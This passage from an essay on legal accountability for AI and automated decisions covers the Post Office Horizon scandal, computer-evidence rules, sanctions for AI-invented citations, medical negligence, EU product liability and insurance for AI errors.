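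In practice, people usually find somebody to blame. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest human, who had only limited control over the system. The operator acts like a car's crumple zone, but protects the system instead of the driver by taking the blame. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 Air France crash, in which ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the automation had helped create the conditions for them. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) adds that US rules make pilots legally responsible even while software is flying the plane.

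An official who signs the AI's reports on heart drugs could easily end up in the same position, because people are poor at catching an AI's errors. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on whether she could have found the mistake in the time available and had the authority to act on it.

One reply to Matthias is that responsibility doesn't require anyone to predict each output. Many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for injuries even if the keeper was careful. A developer can't foresee which verdicts will be wrong, but it knows that some will be, and it chose to sell the system. Britain has written a rule of this kind for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, an authorised company answers for how the car drives, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for it. Under an earlier law, the insurer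 pays injured people first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, has also bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

This shows that somebody can pay without a human signing each verdict, but not that anybody deserves blame. Matthias may be right that sometimes nobody does. The victims of an honest mistake can still reasonably ask for an explanation and redress, and a company can provide both.

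### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The branches were run by subpostmasters, most of them self-employed, who regularly had to check their cash and stock against Horizon's figures. If they had less than Horizon showed, the Post Office made them pay the difference. Many used their savings or borrowed from relatives. Some confirmed accounts they knew were wrong, because otherwise they couldn't open the next day. They could then be charged with false accounting.

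The law had just made computer evidence easier to use in court. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on it to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission recommended abolishing this requirement in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, explains that this puts the burden on whoever disputes the computer's output.

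It is hard to say how much the presumption contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that nobody is known to have quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. The old rule was also a weak safeguard, since in 1993 the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's computerised tills. But a subpostmaster who blamed Horizon had to find a fault in a system whose records belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu, which is the practical effect the presumption's critics object to.

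Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon data. In most of these cases, the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Lee Castleton disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 in a civil case and represented himself because he couldn't afford a lawyer. He lost in 2007, and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

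Meanwhile, people inside both organisations knew that Horizon had faults. Helpline staff told callers that nobody else was having the same trouble. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but defendants didn't see it. Shortly before Misra's trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches, but nobody told her lawyers. Fujitsu could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, warned the Post Office that the Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in several cases had known of bugs and failed to mention them. Lawyers for convicted subpostmasters did not see that advice until 2020.

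Computer Weekly published seven subpostmasters' stories in 2009, and one of the seven, Alan Bates, later led 555 people in suing the Post Office. During the litigation, the Post Office tried to have the judge removed. He refused to step aside, and Sir Peter Coulson refused the Post Office an appeal. Rose (2026), in *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur*, reports on a later suggestion that Coulson refused because the two judges were friends. In December 2019 the court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

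Compensation has since passed £1 billion, but other kinds of accountability have been slower. *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026) reports that the board advising on compensation is worried that regulators lack the powers to investigate the Post Office's lawyers properly. The government's benefits department also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, and *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Computer Weekly, 2026) describes delays in reviewing those cases. Convictions linked to Capture, another Post Office system, were still in dispute in June 2026.

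The presumption also remains in force. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime supporter of the subpostmasters, proposed an amendment that would have let courts admit disputed computer evidence only if they were satisfied that the system was reliable or that no one could reasonably challenge it. Parliament did not adopt it. The government set out the case for a review in its 2025 call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. The call has closed, but the government has not published a response. According to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*, the justice ministry worried that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow cases. That concern is fair for breathalysers and phone records, but less so for a system that hundreds of people say is wrong.

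Auditors, prosecutors and an expert witness all vouched for the output of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, and several of them had professional reputations to lose. Another endorsement would probably have changed little for the subpostmasters, who needed to see the error log.

### The right to challenge the machine

Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge a machine's verdict, with a realistic chance of overturning it if it is wrong. It requires access to the records behind the verdict and a hearing before an independent person who can reverse it. It also depends on who bears the burden of proof.

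Courts mainly see computer output that somebody disputes, so the intuitive presumption that computers work can mislead them even though most computer output is correct. Suppose that 10,000 branches each produce one account a month, and that a bug creates a false shortfall in one account out of 2,000. The system is right 99.95% of the time, but it produces 60 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 30 shortfalls, a court that presumed every shortfall was genuine would be wrong two-thirds of the time.

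The heart drug's manufacturer can contest a rejection because it knows the evidence and has lawyers. A patient harmed by a wrong approval may never suspect the drug, so her ability to contest the approval depends on whether outside researchers can obtain the trial data, the AI's logs and the version of the AI used to evaluate the drug.

US federal courts have been trying to write a rule on machine-generated evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a human expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The rule also covers any AI the expert relied on, but it doesn't clearly apply when someone offers the AI's output without an expert, for example through a technician who only pressed the button. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the law professor Andrea Roth, who points out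 that "the status quo already allows this."

Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated output. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026. In Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair says that most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some thought the problem had not arisen yet, while groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union said it was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed over whether an expert should always have to explain the system or whether unbiased validation tests could be enough.

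The committee declined to advance the rule in May 2026 and redrafted it. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, requires reasonable notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, so evidence from an AI with a strong enough public record might be admitted without an expert.

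Progress has since been slow. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether it needs the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario has moved faster, and *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province expected to have the text of its draft rules in November.

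The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has suggested a different solution, extending the definition of hearsay to AI statements, which Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a witness repeats as evidence of its truth. No current rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, though the same testimony would normally be hearsay if a person had made the identification. Under Bellin's proposal, courts could use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit.

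Furman's committee thought hearsay law was a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A lawyer can question a chatbot, but its answers may be plausible stories or may change under pressure. Running the system again with different inputs, or testing it on cases with known answers, would usually reveal more. The defence needs access to the system for either test, so a right to test it may matter more than whether the law treats its output as expert opinion or hearsay.

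### What a lawyer's signature does

In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign every document she files for a client. Her signature certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or a serious argument for changing it. If that is untrue, for instance because she cited invented cases, a judge can punish her, whether the mistake came from her, a junior colleague or a chatbot.

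In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer who used ChatGPT was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the brief. The colleague had not read the cases in it. In 2023 the judge fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He objected most to their standing by the cases after the court questioned them.

The sanctions have not ended the problem. By spring 2026, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,000 court decisions involving AI-invented material. Many of those cases involved people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose. In February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief with invented quotations, and indicated that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more candid. The law firm Baker Botts now tells lawyers in eastern Virginia to expect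 sanctions for "ghost citations".

The rising count doesn't prove that signatures fail to deter, since far more people are using AI to write briefs. Even if signatures deter little, they make it easy to identify who must correct the brief and answer the judge's questions. Blaming the signer is also fair, because looking up a case takes a few minutes. But an official who signs an AI's forecast of deaths prevented over ten years would be responsible for an error she had no practical way to find.

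### Who pays now

When a doctor uses an AI, courts will mostly look first at the doctor's conduct. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, examines how English law should treat diagnostic systems that outperform doctors on average. Under that law, a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided that the opinion withstands logical scrutiny. Berz argues that an AI's better average doesn't by itself oblige her to use it, because the AI may not be better than she is or better for a given patient, and a good average can hide poor results for a minority.

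On this account, the doctor has a duty to use the AI only if a regulator has approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it, and she has enough information about its scope and limits. She would then need a reason not to use it, such as evidence that it performs badly for patients like hers, and unease would not be enough. She has a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if she can also understand, in clinical terms, why the AI made it. Following an endorsed system gives her a good initial defence, unless she ignored symptoms that contradicted its recommendation.

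This protects doctors from having to obey a machine they can't question, but some patients will suffer because a doctor reasonably declined correct advice. Berz accepts that because the test for negligence is whether a person's conduct was reasonable, not whether it produced the best average result.

Berz's treatment of missing records would have helped the subpostmasters. English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. In one case, an employer had not carried out required noise assessments, so the court viewed a worker's evidence about the noise more favourably. Similarly, a court might draw conclusions in a patient's favour if a hospital deleted an AI's outputs or never recorded why a doctor overrode them. In another case, a missing call log didn't count against the defendant because there was no duty to preserve it. Clear duties to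 keep logs would therefore make this protection much stronger.

The manufacturer may also have to pay. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive makes both defect and causation easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

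But a wrong answer does not necessarily make a product defective. The product must lack the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a company says its AI misses 5% of tumours, and it does miss 5%, a court may well decide that the AI is not defective. The patients whose tumours it missed might then receive no compensation. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss or imprisonment, so most of the harm Horizon caused subpostmasters would fall outside it.

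The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm, and leaves compensation to other laws. Developers of high-risk AI must design it so that people can oversee it, including by disregarding its output or stopping it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A separate proposal on AI liability would have made it easier to sue, but the European Commission withdrew it.

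American developers face a mixture of state negligence and product liability laws. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That wording fits an AI agent that breaks into someone's computer better than an AI that gives an agency a mistaken opinion about a drug.

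### Could insurance replace the signature?

A legislature could go further and make the developer pay for every harmful error, whether or not the AI was defective, and require it to carry insurance. Patients would no longer have to prove that anyone was careless, but they would still have to show that the error caused their injury, which is hard when a drug's harm looks like ordinary heart disease.

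In the CAST trial, 63 patients died on the drugs. About 26 of those deaths would have been expected at the placebo group's death rate of 3.5%, so the drugs probably caused about 37, or 58%, but nobody can say which ones. If a court accepted those statistics as proof, every family could show that the drug was more likely than not to blame, and the company would pay for all 63 deaths. If the drugs had raised mortality only from 3.5% to 5%, they would have caused 30% of the deaths, and no family could have met that standard. Berz describes English courts struggling with a version of this problem when they considered whether a product must at least double a risk for a claimant to succeed. A fund that paid each family in proportion to the probability that the drug caused the death would avoid this all-or-nothing result.

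Liability also gives the developer a reason to be careful, but only to the extent that victims win compensation. Suppose an extra test costs $3 million and would prevent ten deaths, each worth $1 million in compensation. A developer that expected to pay for all ten would run the test. If only two families are likely to win their claims, skipping the test is cheaper. Patients who die waiting for a wrongly rejected drug have no claim, so a developer that paid only for wrong approvals would have a reason to make its AI too strict.

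Insurers can supply some of the missing care. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it had to pay when they exploded. An insurer of AI systems could similarly demand audits, logs and a test of each new version, and charge more to developers with bad records. It would then be a kind of validator, and the risk of losing its own money may motivate it more than reputation motivates an official.

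But medical AI is harder to insure than boilers or doctors. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 doctors, each with an independent 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million claim. It can expect about 10 claims a year, and very rarely more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 clinics use the same AI, which has a 1% chance a year of developing a flaw that harms one patient at every clinic, leading to a $1 million claim each time. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Some American insurers have begun excluding generative AI from business policies. If insurers cap their cover, a government fund may have to pay the rest, and the developer then has less reason to be careful.

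Insurance is the least likely to produce an explanation. An insurer usually wants to settle cheaply, and a settlement can keep the facts confidential. In 2019 the Post Office settled with 555 claimants for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs and funding. If it had settled before the trial, the claimants would have been paid sooner, but the court might never have ruled on Horizon's bugs, and people with convictions would have lost some of their best evidence.

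New Zealand has separated compensation from blame since 1974. A public scheme pays people injured in accidents regardless of fault, and they mostly can't sue for compensation. The scheme did not stop a doctor at an Auckland hospital from going against the medical opinion of the time and leaving women with precancerous changes untreated so that he could study them. After an inquiry exposed this in 1988, the country created an independent commissioner who investigates patients' complaints and can refer cases for disciplinary proceedings.

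An AI that approved heart drugs would need a similar investigator, with access to its logs and the power to suspend it. Suspending one version would stop its errors everywhere at once, which is much quicker than finding and retraining every doctor who shares a mistaken belief. But every agency that relied on that version would have no reviewer until someone found the fault, unless some had kept enough human experts to take over.
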